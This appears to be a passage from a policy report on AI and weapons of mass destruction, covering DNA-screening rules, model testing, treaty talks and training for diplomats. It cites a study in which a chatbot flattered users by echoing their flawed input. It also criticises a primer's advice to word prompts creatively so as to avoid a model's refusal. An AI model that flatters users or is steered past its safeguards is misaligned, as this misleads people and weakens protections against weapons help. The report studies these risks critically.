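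The rule stalled when a new president took office. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace it. The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the order's deadline, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an article from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. The White House had lost most of its biosecurity staff, which may help to explain the delay.

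The new policy is stricter. When it takes full effect in October 2027, federally funded researchers may buy only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must block any job that the software has not cleared. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, cites a report in the journal Science in which Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

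The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told Science that it applies only in the United States and only to new DNA printers, although many older ones are in use. NIST has to write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the suppliers, but the White House has not guaranteed the money for this.

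Better knowledge of AI would not close these gaps. A rule that depends on federal funding covers only those who take the money, and Congress would have to extend it to everyone else. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, are meant to do that. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, reports that five Republicans and five Democrats in Congress signed a letter calling for mandatory standards. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and makers of synthetic DNA in asking for a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) also mentions former White House officials among the signatories. The AI companies have an interest here because another industry would pay for screening, but DNA makers signed as well.

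There is so much agreement about the remedy that a lack of understanding is probably not why it hasn't been adopted. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, lists congressional gridlock and limits of jurisdiction among the main difficulties. NTI wants Congress to pass a single bill early in 2027, with binding rules a year later. Even on that schedule, the rules would come about 26 years after the poliovirus experiment.

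Understanding AI does matter for one technical question, which is whether screening software can recognise harmful sequences designed by AI. The software looks for sequences linked to known dangers, so it could miss these. NTI therefore wants NIST to test it against AI-designed sequences. An official who thinks of AI only as a chatbot might not know to ask for this test.

### Testing models for weapons risks

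Gaps in model testing are better evidence that attention has gone to the wrong danger. Hersman and Nelson complain that some AI companies publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic, but not of whether the same models could aid a chemical or explosive attack. They also think the focus on lone attackers means that states and terrorist groups get dangerously little scrutiny.

The imbalance is partly deliberate, because a pandemic could kill the most people. Some of the missing tests would also require classified information, which diplomats could not supply even if they were better informed.

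Laboratory trials also take too long to run before each model release. Luca Righetti, writing for METR, explains that developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, whereas Active Site's trial took four people more than a year to set up and run. He wants trials twice a year to check the quick tests that developers run for each release. If a trial found more danger than expected, developers could tighten their safeguards, but this would not work for models that anyone can download.

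Governments could do more testing themselves. The United States and Britain began testing unreleased models in 2024, under voluntary agreements with developers. But Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 US national security practitioners in *AI and the Future of National Security*, and the respondents agreed that their government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. NIST, which houses the American testing centre, must now also write the DNA standards.

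This survey comes closest so far to measuring what officials believe about AI and weapons, although it covered much more than WMD and was not a survey of diplomats. Most respondents put the risk of a catastrophe from AI at or above the level they would personally accept. In the foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner, who heads the institute that ran the survey, write that these practitioners have largely reached the right conclusion but that this has not led their institutions to act. If so, a lack of understanding is not the main obstacle. However, the claim that the practitioners are right is Shanahan and Reiner's own judgement, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, supported the project.

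### Export controls and inspections

States have disagreed for decades about controls on sensitive exports. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge a refused licence, while exporting countries insist on deciding for themselves whether a sale could contribute to a weapon. Richard Guthrie, in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), calls this group of issues probably the most challenging in the current talks on biological weapons. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates controls on nuclear exports, decides by consensus, and its members include Russia and China. Commercial interests and rivalry explain most of the delay in such forums.

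AI creates the same problem for export controls as 3D printing, because a model can be sent as a file. Officials who don't know this may control the wrong thing. But a single government can act quickly once it has identified a specific item. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of certain laboratory instruments, partly because they produce data useful for training biological AI tools.

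Misunderstanding of AI matters even less for IAEA safeguards. The agency's main problems are limited access, above all in Iran, and too little money. A ministry that underrates AI might refuse to pay for better analysis tools, but the IAEA's budget was under strain anyway.

### Talks on the three treaties

The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have spent four years negotiating ways to strengthen it. They had hoped to finish by the end of 2025, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), but their last five-day session did not open until 7 December 2026. By the end of August they had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft. But they work by consensus, and any state may withdraw its agreement to individual parts if they cannot agree on the whole draft.

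The remaining disputes are mostly about power and money. In August the chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, set aside three subjects as too difficult to settle at once: where decisions should require consensus, how much the annual meeting of parties may decide, and economic and trade sanctions. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions. The United States questioned wording about legally binding verification and opposed letting non-parties, such as the EU, pay into a new fund. Some delegations had only one person available most of the time, so they could not follow all the small groups negotiating in parallel.

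Leading figures in the talks have cited AI as a reason to hurry. Meyer opened the August session by mentioning reports of AI-designed viruses. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the December session that AI and other advances make it easier to get the means to develop biological weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

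The dispute over scientific advice reverses Bajema's argument, because political disagreement has helped to keep the knowledge gap open for four years. The draft would create a mechanism to advise the parties on new science and technology, which is what governments confused about AI need. In February some delegations wanted its reports to be unanimous, while others feared that detailed rules would hamper the experts. Delegations also disagreed about whether the experts should have to wait for a five-yearly review conference before forming a group on a new topic. In August they settled on annual reports, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) counts the mechanism among the areas of measurable progress.

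Disagreement about facts might most easily serve as an excuse for delay on verification. Some experts doubt that anyone can verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, because the same equipment can make a medicine or a weapon. But the United States rejected the main proposal for verification in 2001, long before the current interest in AI.

Exaggerated hopes for AI could now give governments another reason to wait. In September 2025 President Trump promised the UN General Assembly "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, writes that no specialist expects AI alone to fill the gap in verification, and that the administration had taken no further action by December. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons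 Convention?* adds that AI cannot create a verification system that the parties have not agreed to. Fluegel still saw the speech as a political opening, since it came from a country that had long resisted such proposals, and Russia called the idea "brilliant". But in 2026 the United States was still arguing about what states should have to accept, which better software can't settle.

The 2026 NPT review conference deadlocked over Iran. The US delegation insisted on criticising Iran in the final document, according to diplomats quoted anonymously in Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that the 2015 and 2022 conferences also broke down over a single regional issue.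 Both took place before ChatGPT's release, so these conferences can fail without confusion about AI. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for refusing to talk seriously about disarmament.

Only Russia opposed the earlier drafts' wording on AI in nuclear command, which negotiators later dropped, according to an opinion article published by InDepthNews. A nuclear power is more likely to resist such wording because it dislikes limits on its own forces than because it misunderstands the technology. Even if the wording had stayed in, it would have failed with the rest of the document.

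The OPCW is in a better position than the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention. It already has scientific advisers, whose working group on AI produced the kind of shared assessment those parties lack. Its members can also decide by a two-thirds majority when they fail to reach consensus. But the working group's proposals, such as a list of companies that offer AI tools for planning chemical synthesis, are only advice, and some depend on companies that the treaty does not bind directly. The group reported in March 2026, so it is too early to treat slow follow-up as evidence of confusion.

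### Do imagined attacks crowd out real ones?

Arnold and Mauroni argue that hypothetical AI-enabled attacks distract the United States from weapons that states already have or use. One of their examples is Russia's use of chloropicrin, a First World War choking agent, in Ukraine. The US government made the same accusation in May 2024, and Dutch and German intelligence services called the practice widespread in July 2025, but Russia denies it.

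Arnold and Mauroni's own evidence shows neither a rise in spending on biological threats after 2022 nor a fall in spending on older threats, one of which we would expect if fear of AI had driven the budget. They write that the Pentagon's budget for chemical and biological defence has been largely flat for 20 years, a period that includes Syria's chemical attacks. Even real attacks, years before chatbots became a concern, therefore did not lead to a lasting increase. If the budget was flat in cash terms, inflation has also reduced what it buys by more than a third. Federal requests for biodefence money fell by nearly half in 2025, although fear of AI-made pandemics should have increased them.

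Arnold and Mauroni also think that new fears spread the same money over more possible weapons, leaving less for equipment that soldiers can use now. This could happen while total spending stays flat, but they give no figures. Testing the idea would require comparing spending on each threat before and after 2022.

International agendas provide even less support. In 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention chose seven topics for their talks, none of them specifically about AI. At the NPT conference, the dispute over Iran decided the outcome and the wording on AI was dropped, although the United Nations listed AI among the mounting threats when the meeting ended. Current conflicts seem to have crowded AI out of diplomacy.

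The claim fits press coverage better, and also model testing, where pandemics have received more attention than chemistry. But neither shows that governments neglected Ukraine as a result. Officials were already worried about AI and biology in 2024, when the United States announced sanctions on Russian organisations along with its accusation.

### Acting before the facts are settled

Companies and legislators have also acted without waiting for the experts to agree. Anthropic adopted stricter model safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Righetti recommends this kind of early action. Filters for dangerous questions probably take months to build, so a developer that waits for a trial to prove the need will be late.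 Adopting filters early also gives developers time to make their models refuse fewer legitimate scientific questions. But companies can reverse voluntary measures, and Hersman and Nelson write that major developers have been backtracking on safety commitments.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. One such risk is a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law excludes information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, so its definition is close to the idea of uplift. California's legislators were therefore able to define the danger precisely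 while experts still disagreed about its size.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers these weapons and, after amendments, closely follows California's law. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". Its preamble mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, including the possibility that AI lowers the barriers to making weapons. A voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act requires signatories to always examine these risks, along with three other kinds.

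None of these laws specifies how much help from a model is too much. They largely leave developers to set their own thresholds, so even a detailed law can rest on a vague idea of the danger. Some government policies have the same problem. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) covers a July 2026 policy on risky biological research. The monitoring that policy calls for is a sensible start, but it does not by itself commit anyone to a particular control. A clearer understanding of AI could help in practice, because somebody has to decide which test result should trigger which response.

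### Measures that suit either view of the risk

Some measures make sense whether AI helps attackers a great deal or hardly at all:

| Measure | If AI helps attackers a lot | If AI helps them little |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Obstructs people with good advice from AI | Obstructs people who learned elsewhere |
| Disease monitoring, vaccines and hospital preparations | Limits the harm from more frequent attacks | Limits the harm from natural outbreaks |
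| Guarding nuclear material | Stops groups that have solved other problems | Stops groups that already had the skills |
| Regular laboratory trials | Give early warning that stricter rules are needed | Give grounds for relaxing some rules |
| Records of real attempts | Reveal new methods | Keep existing threats in view |

Gronvall considers DNA screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, whatever the origin of the next pandemic. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), is similarly broad. It has a chapter on prevention and others on detecting outbreaks, tracing their source, responding and recovering. Much of that work would be useful however an attacker had acquired the necessary knowledge.

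A measure still has to be worth its price to people who think the risk is low. The middle half of the forecasters questioned about the laboratory trial initially put the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005 to 1 per cent. If such an outbreak would cost $1 trillion and a measure would prevent one in ten, the measure would be worth $5 million a year at the low end of the range and $1 billion at the high end. If it cost $3 million a year, people at both ends should support it. If it cost $50 million a year, it would be worthwhile only for those who put the yearly risk at 0.05 per cent or more. Preparing for natural outbreaks is easier to justify because much of its value does not depend on attackers.

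## What training exists, and what kind would narrow the gap?

The first of the eight recommendations in Bajema and Zarka's 2025 paper is to fund training that explains AI to policymakers and diplomats and gives them practical ways to assess its risks. Bajema had already tried this in a workshop for 21 diplomats and policymakers in Vienna on 4 September 2024. According to the VCDNP, which hosted it, she started with the history of AI since the 1950s, including the "AI winters" when progress stalled. She then explained supervised learning (training a model on labelled examples), unsupervised learning (having it find patterns in unlabelled data) and reinforcement learning (training it by trial and error with rewards). She also covered the difference between predictive and generative AI, the difficulty of explaining a model's decisions, bias from mostly Western data, and the danger of hackers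 altering a model. At the end she used ChatGPT to draft policy briefs and Google's Gemini to simulate diplomatic scenarios, and gave advice on how to write prompts, the instructions users type.

Few courses combine AI and WMD as directly as this workshop did. But the VCDNP's account does not record what participants believed before or after it, so the account cannot show whether the workshop narrowed the gap. It mentions that participants were particularly interested in the advice on prompts, which is more useful for office work than for judging a threat.

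Bajema's primer, published three months later, ends with a worksheet that lists ten kinds of predictive tool, such as anomaly detection, and six kinds of generative tool, such as code generation. For each, readers write down how "nefarious actors" might use it and how policymakers might. The exercise makes people name a specific tool instead of talking about "AI", which is one of Bajema's main aims. But it has no column for the weapon, the stage of work or the obstacles an attacker would face. A reader could fill all 32 boxes with imaginable uses and finish more alarmed but no better at telling which uses are likely.

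### Courses on AI and courses on weapons

Most other training covers AI or WMD, but not both. UNITAR, the UN training institute, held two sessions on AI and diplomacy in spring 2024 for missions in Geneva, UN staff and diplomatic academies. It has also offered a three-day online certificate in which participants can build a chatbot to help them prepare for negotiations. Diplo, which trains diplomats, advertised a five-week online course for June 2026 at €500, with modules on negotiation and reporting and a warning about relying too heavily on AI. In December 2025 the Dutch institute Clingendael taught a four-day online course for officials from ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc. The course covered civil and military AI governance, and groups analysed the most pressing AI risks for their own institutions, according to Clingendael's *ASEAN officials and diplomats deepen regional cooperation on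 AI diplomacy* (2026). None of these organisations lists a session on WMD.

Courses on weapons of mass destruction (WMD) spend little time on AI. The Asser Institute's *Annual OPCW – Asser Training Programme* describes a week-long course in The Hague in October 2026, priced at €1,895. The timetable has two 90-minute sessions on WMD and emerging technologies, one of them about biology, and an hour-long simulation of export controls. No session has AI in its title, though the subject probably came up, as it did in 2024 according to a participant's account, *ASSER's Disarmament and Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction Training Programme 2024* (Proglio, 2024). The VCDNP's *Spring 2026 Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Short Course* reports that 22 diplomats from 20 countries attended its five-day course on nuclear weapons in March 2026.

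An official who took one course on AI and one on nuclear safeguards would learn how language models work and how inspectors account for uranium. Neither course would teach them to judge whether a model's help matters at a particular stage of a weapons programme, which is the question they are most likely to get wrong.

The organisers describe topics, attendance and lively discussion, but none reports evidence that participants made better judgements afterwards. The Asser timetable includes a half-hour evaluation of the programme, but such sessions usually collect opinions, and people can enjoy a course without learning much. The courses may work well, but a ministry choosing between them has no results to compare.

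### Matching training to the mistake

Training can take at least five forms, each suited to a different error:

| Training | Error it could correct | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| How AI works | Treating AI as one thing | How much AI helps a real attacker |
| Hands-on use | Trusting fluent answers, or assuming that old limits still apply | Risks that ordinary users never see |
| Reading evidence | Mistaking a test score for ability, or a design for a weapon | Questions that nobody has measured |
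| Exercises and simulations | Choosing a measure that does not fit the threat | How likely the scenario is |
| Forecasting with feedback | Overconfidence | What to do about the risk |

Lessons on how AI works can make people feel better informed. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a lesson in which people play a language model going through training. The 141 people who took it averaged 55.2 on a self-reported measure of AI literacy, clearly higher than the average of 51.4 for 133 people in a control group.

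Practice can change how people use AI. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that, after a short workshop, middle-school pupils working on science problems were less willing than a control group to accept vague prompts and asked more follow-up questions. Diplomats differ from middle-school pupils, but they also need to notice when a question is too vague to get a useful answer.

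A chatbot can also repeat a user's own mistakes. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), 60 people completed ranking tasks about survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People who started with worse rankings got worse advice, because the model tended to build on what they had told it. The advice improved after participants received training in how to write prompts, though some errors still carried over. Everyone received some form of training, so part of the improvement may have come from practice. If an official who already believes that AI has made biological weapons easy to build uses a chatbot to think through the threat, it may repeat that belief back in more polished wording.

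### When a little knowledge misleads

A short introduction to AI might make some people's judgement worse. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants then usually received advice, said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

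People who knew least about AI switched their answers after its advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 25 per cent among those with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident. If they are right, a half-day course could lead complete beginners to trust AI too readily.

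This is a reasonable worry, but the study compared different people at one moment rather than testing a course, and those with a moderate background may have differed in other ways. Its measure of background included hearing about AI from friends and using everyday apps, as well as factual knowledge. Only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so there is little evidence about real experts. Switching was also sometimes right, because some of the advice was correct.

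A follow-up study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, which teaches all its students about AI. It compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Cadets followed wrong advice from AI in 3.9 per cent of all trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. The estimates were about 8 and 18 per cent for trials in which the advice was wrong, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task. But both groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45 per cent of trials.

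The result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that training made the difference. The cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and they took the test in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The equal rejection of good advice may be more useful to course designers. Policymakers have underestimated AI as well as overestimated it, and a course that teaches only suspicion would address only the overestimation.

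Longer training does not make people immune either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, including how to write prompts and evaluate a model's answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the others. About 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented a larger drop. Still, these doctors remained vulnerable after 20 hours of training, which is about the minimum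 that Diplo expects of its students.

Expertise in a subject seems to partly protect people from accepting an AI's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from about 82 to 46 per cent. A weapons specialist will probably catch more of a chatbot's mistakes than a generalist, but is unlikely to catch them all.

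A reminder at the moment of decision may work better than a course taken months earlier. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases using ChatGPT, with errors planted in some of its answers. Half of them also saw how accurate ChatGPT usually is and a traffic-light rating of each answer, based on three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Ministries could copy the idea cheaply by labelling every claim about AI in a briefing with the model it concerns, when that model was tested, and what it was compared with.

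### Reading evidence

Training in how to read studies has the least direct evidence behind it, but it fits the known errors best. Much of the confusion described in earlier sections came from misreading results rather than from not understanding how neural networks work. Commentators treated predicted toxicity as proven, and they applied the results of a test on novices to everyone.

The main lessons could be taught in a morning. Participants could start with the computer-based trial in which novices with AI were "4.16 times more accurate", and compare that figure, which is an odds ratio, with the actual success rates. They could then work out how large an effect is still compatible with the results of the laboratory trial that found no significant difference. An official who had done both exercises would be less easily alarmed by the first result or reassured by the second.

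The published trials of what people can do with AI all concern biology, so the course would also have to teach people to recognise when no comparable evidence exists and to ask specialists for a range instead of a single confident figure.

### Exercises and simulations

*Students Learn Valuable Diplomacy Lessons In Arms Control Simulation* (Erath, 2026) describes an exercise at American University in Washington on 27 April 2026, in which students negotiated a fictional treaty on AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Five teams represented the five nuclear-weapon states in the NPT. Each had a draft treaty, a summary of its national position and limits it could not cross. All agreed in general that humans should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but they disagreed about how to check compliance. The US team wanted strict verification, while the Chinese team tied the treaty to pledges never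 to use nuclear weapons first. The draft let each state choose its own verification methods from a menu. A late compromise that would have required several methods failed to win consensus, and the teams ran out of time after two and a half hours.

Several students said agreement would have been fairly easy without instructions from their capitals. That matches the real treaty talks, where conflicting interests have caused more delay than confusion about AI has. However, the organisers wrote the instructions, so the deadlock partly reflects the organisers' view of how such talks go. The students also seem to have learned more about diplomacy than about AI, though Erath reports only their remarks and no measurement of what they knew before and after.

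An exercise could teach more about AI if the technology affected what happened. For example, a team might receive an alert from an early-warning system that is right 99.99 per cent of the time, and have to work out whether a real attack or a false alarm is more likely. Designers should also let attackers fail, which the smallpox exercises of the early 2000s did not do because they assumed a successful attack. If each team drew its scenario from a set in which most plots fail at some stage, teams would see where plots fail.

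### Forecasting with feedback

Of the kinds of training for officials, training to reduce overconfidence has the best evidence. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Friedman collected more than 60,000 probability estimates from 1,894 military and civilian officials at four defence colleges. The officials came from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries. Most of the questions were about facts, such as whether NATO spends more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true less than 60 per cent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

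Before they started, Friedman gave a random subset of the officials a text that took about two minutes to read. It included a graph showing that earlier participants had been overconfident, and explained that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain. He then compared the groups' Brier scores, which measure the squared gap between a stated probability and what turned out to be true. Lower scores are better. Giving 90 per cent to a true statement scores 0.01, while giving 90 per cent to a false one scores 0.81. Officials who had read the text averaged 0.274 and the others 0.291.

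That is a real improvement for two minutes' work, but even the officials who had read the text scored worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering "50 per cent" to every question. Friedman surveyed people only once, so he could not tell how long the effect lasts. He points to the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study led by Philip Tetlock, Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which people randomly assigned to an hour of online training made significantly better forecasts. The project also identified methods whose benefits lasted. Several military colleges have since added Friedman's training to their core courses, according to ScienceBlog.

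The lesson needs adapting for weapons of mass destruction. Nearly all the improvement in Friedman's experiment came from officials moving their answers closer to 50 per cent. That helps when about half the statements they are judging are true, but it would be harmful for rare disasters. An official who puts the yearly chance of a major human-caused outbreak at 0.3 per cent and moves a tenth of the way towards 50 per cent ends up above 5 per cent, almost 18 times the original estimate. Training for this field should therefore teach people to start from how often something has happened, and give them practice on questions that will be answered within months, such as the results of the next laboratory trial.

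The primer's worksheet asks only how attackers could use each tool. It would be a better exercise with another column for why each attempt might fail, because officials seem to find it easier to think of reasons why a statement might be true than why it might be false. Friedman also asked some officials how likely it was that one armed group had killed more civilians than another, and asked others the reverse. Across 280 such pairs, the average answers added up to 110 per cent instead of 100.

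### Hazards for trainers

Course material on AI goes out of date quickly. Bajema wrote that many models had advanced even in the few months she spent on the primer. Parts of her 2024 workshop are still accurate, including its description of the three ways to train a model and its point that people struggle to explain a model's decisions. Her distinction between predictive and generative AI is still useful, although more systems now combine the two.

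Other parts are out of date. She reassured participants that AI was far from matching human abilities across the board, but that is much less reassuring now that models outscore most virologists on practical questions. She also said that AI was of limited use "for now" in drafting negotiation texts. Models write much better today, but a delegate still has to check their wording.

The practical tips went out of date fastest, although participants had found them especially interesting. The primer suggested adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt, while noting that OpenAI's newest model already reasoned that way by itself. Most leading models now do. It also advised readers to look up facts with an ordinary web search, which many chatbots now run themselves. A course will last longer if it spends less time on tips and more on questions that apply to any model, such as who tested it, on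 whom and compared with what. Trainers could also date every slide and drop any claim that nobody has checked for six months.

Vivid demonstrations, such as the test tubes that impressed officials in 2023, are another hazard, because they can raise fear without showing how likely an attack is. A trainer who uses one can run the same harmless request through a chatbot and a search engine, then ask the group what the difference proves. It would also help to ask participants to estimate the probability of an attack before and after the demonstration. If the demonstration raises everyone's estimate without providing new evidence about likelihood, the group has learned that it can react to a demonstration more strongly than the evidence justifies.

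Trainers, like the companies and research centres that already brief officials, may also gain from promoting a particular view of the risk. Ministries can't avoid such trainers, because most people who know the subject have interests of this kind, but they can invite two speakers with opposing interests and have someone else measure the training's results.

Trainers need to handle sensitive information carefully, even in an introductory class. The primer suggests using a chatbot to fill in the worksheet, including the column for nefarious actors, and tells readers that they may have to be creative with their prompts to avoid a refusal. This is poor advice for officials because it encourages them to work around model safeguards and could leave alarming questions on a company's servers under a diplomat's name. If a prompt succeeded, the class might also see material that nobody should circulate.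 Trainers can teach risk assessment with published results and general descriptions of attackers, without asking anyone to devise a method.

### Advisers instead of courses

A ministry might do better to hire an adviser who already understands AI than to train its officials. An adviser can keep up with new models and answer a question on the day a decision is due, whereas an official may have forgotten most of a course by then. The two options could take similar amounts of staff time. If 100 officials each spend five days on training once in a three-year posting, the training takes about 170 working days a year, or roughly three-quarters of one adviser's time, and the ministry may also have to pay course fees.

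Advisers have weaknesses too. The virologists who predicted the results of the laboratory trial of novices overestimated success rates more than the generalist forecasters did. An adviser may know machine learning but little about weapons, or the reverse, and officials who cannot question the advice will repeat its mistakes. Advisers also can't help with questions nobody thinks to ask, such as whether DNA screening can recognise sequences designed by AI.

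Small delegations can't afford their own advisers, so they need to share them, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention already share the OPCW's. Bajema and Zarka propose networks that bring together industry, universities, governments and civil society, and regular tests of many models to see how much they could help with weapons. The networks and tests could together supply a short briefing every six months on what has changed. Experts who give probabilities in these briefings could keep a record of their accuracy, so ministries could learn whom to trust on which subject.

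Training and advice work best together. Officials don't need to follow every new model if an adviser does, but they need enough practice with evidence to notice when an answer is vague, out of date or about the wrong kind of attacker. That practice takes hours rather than weeks, so the longer courses make more sense for the few people who will write a ministry's AI policy.

### A module in outline

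A 90-minute session could give officials this practice using Active Site's published trial, in which novices tried to complete laboratory tasks with or without AI. It would work as follows:

1. **Estimate.** The trainer describes the participants, the eight weeks of work and the three core tasks, but not the results. Everyone privately writes down what share of each group finished all three tasks, with a range they are 90 per cent sure contains the answer.
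2. **See the outcome.** The trainer reveals that 6.6 per cent succeeded with the internet alone and 5.2 per cent with AI as well. The group also sees that the true ratio between the two could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62.
3. **Explain the error.** Participants work out which part of their estimate was wrong, and why.
4. **Face the opposite surprise.** They guess when AI would match a top team of virologists on a written test, then learn that most forecasters had expected this after 2030 and that it had happened by April 2025.
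5. **Choose a control.** Each small group receives a description of an attacker and a stage of work, picks one measure and says what evidence would change its mind.

Suppose a participant guessed that 20 per cent would succeed without AI and 50 per cent with it. The first figure is about 13 percentage points too high and the second about 45. But the guess implies that AI multiplies the success rate by 2.5, which is just within the plausible range. The participant clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but the trial can't rule out their view of how much AI helps. Discussing this distinction for ten minutes will probably help people understand the trial better than hearing only that AI made no difference.

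The fourth step is included because people may overgeneralize from a single surprising result. They may conclude that experts always overestimate AI if they see only the laboratory result, or that experts always underestimate it if they see only the test scores. For the same reason, the trainer should mention the later finding that newer models avoid several of the mistakes that spoiled many novices' plans.

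In the last step, one group's card might describe three people with biology degrees and no institutional backing who need to obtain synthetic DNA. Screening orders is a sensible choice because they depend on a supplier. Another group's card might describe a state laboratory that makes its own DNA and runs its own AI model. Order screening and the safeguards on a public chatbot would hardly affect it, so that group might choose intelligence work or better disease monitoring. Before recommending a measure, participants practise naming the actor and the stage, which vague warnings about "AI and WMD" leave out. They never need to discuss how to make anything.

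### Testing whether it works

To test whether the module works, an organiser could randomly split the officials who sign up into two groups, with one taking it now and the other a few months later. Both groups would answer the same questions before the first group's session, soon after it, and three months later, while the second group is still waiting to take the module. The questions should cover trials and model tests that the module does not mention, preferably ones whose results are not yet public, so that nobody can answer from memory.

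The waiting group matters because people may improve without training. They get used to the questions, and news about AI reaches everyone. Take these invented Brier scores:

| | Before | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the module | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Still waiting | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.02 |

The first group improved by 0.05 and the waiting group improved by 0.02 without the module, so the improvement attributable to the module is 0.03. An organiser who tested only the first group would put it at 0.05. A third group that heard an ordinary lecture of the same length would show whether the estimating and feedback helped more than the information alone.

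The test should also check officials' decisions. Graders who don't know who has taken the module could judge whether the control each official chooses fits a new attacker and stage. If 40 per cent of untrained officials choose well and the module raises this to 60 per cent, detecting the gain reliably would take about 97 people in each group, or roughly nine courses the size of the VCDNP's. With ten people in each group, the test would probably detect only a rise to more than 90 per cent. Several training centres would therefore have to use the same questions and pool their results.

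For some of the questions, the correct answer should be that AI helped a great deal, and for others that it helped little or not at all. If trained officials do better on the second kind but worse on the first, the module has made them more sceptical without improving their judgement. The organiser should also ask separately how likely an outcome is and what action to take, so that graders don't mark down an official who is merely cautious. Someone other than the trainer should write the questions, since a trainer who knows them can teach to the test without meaning to.
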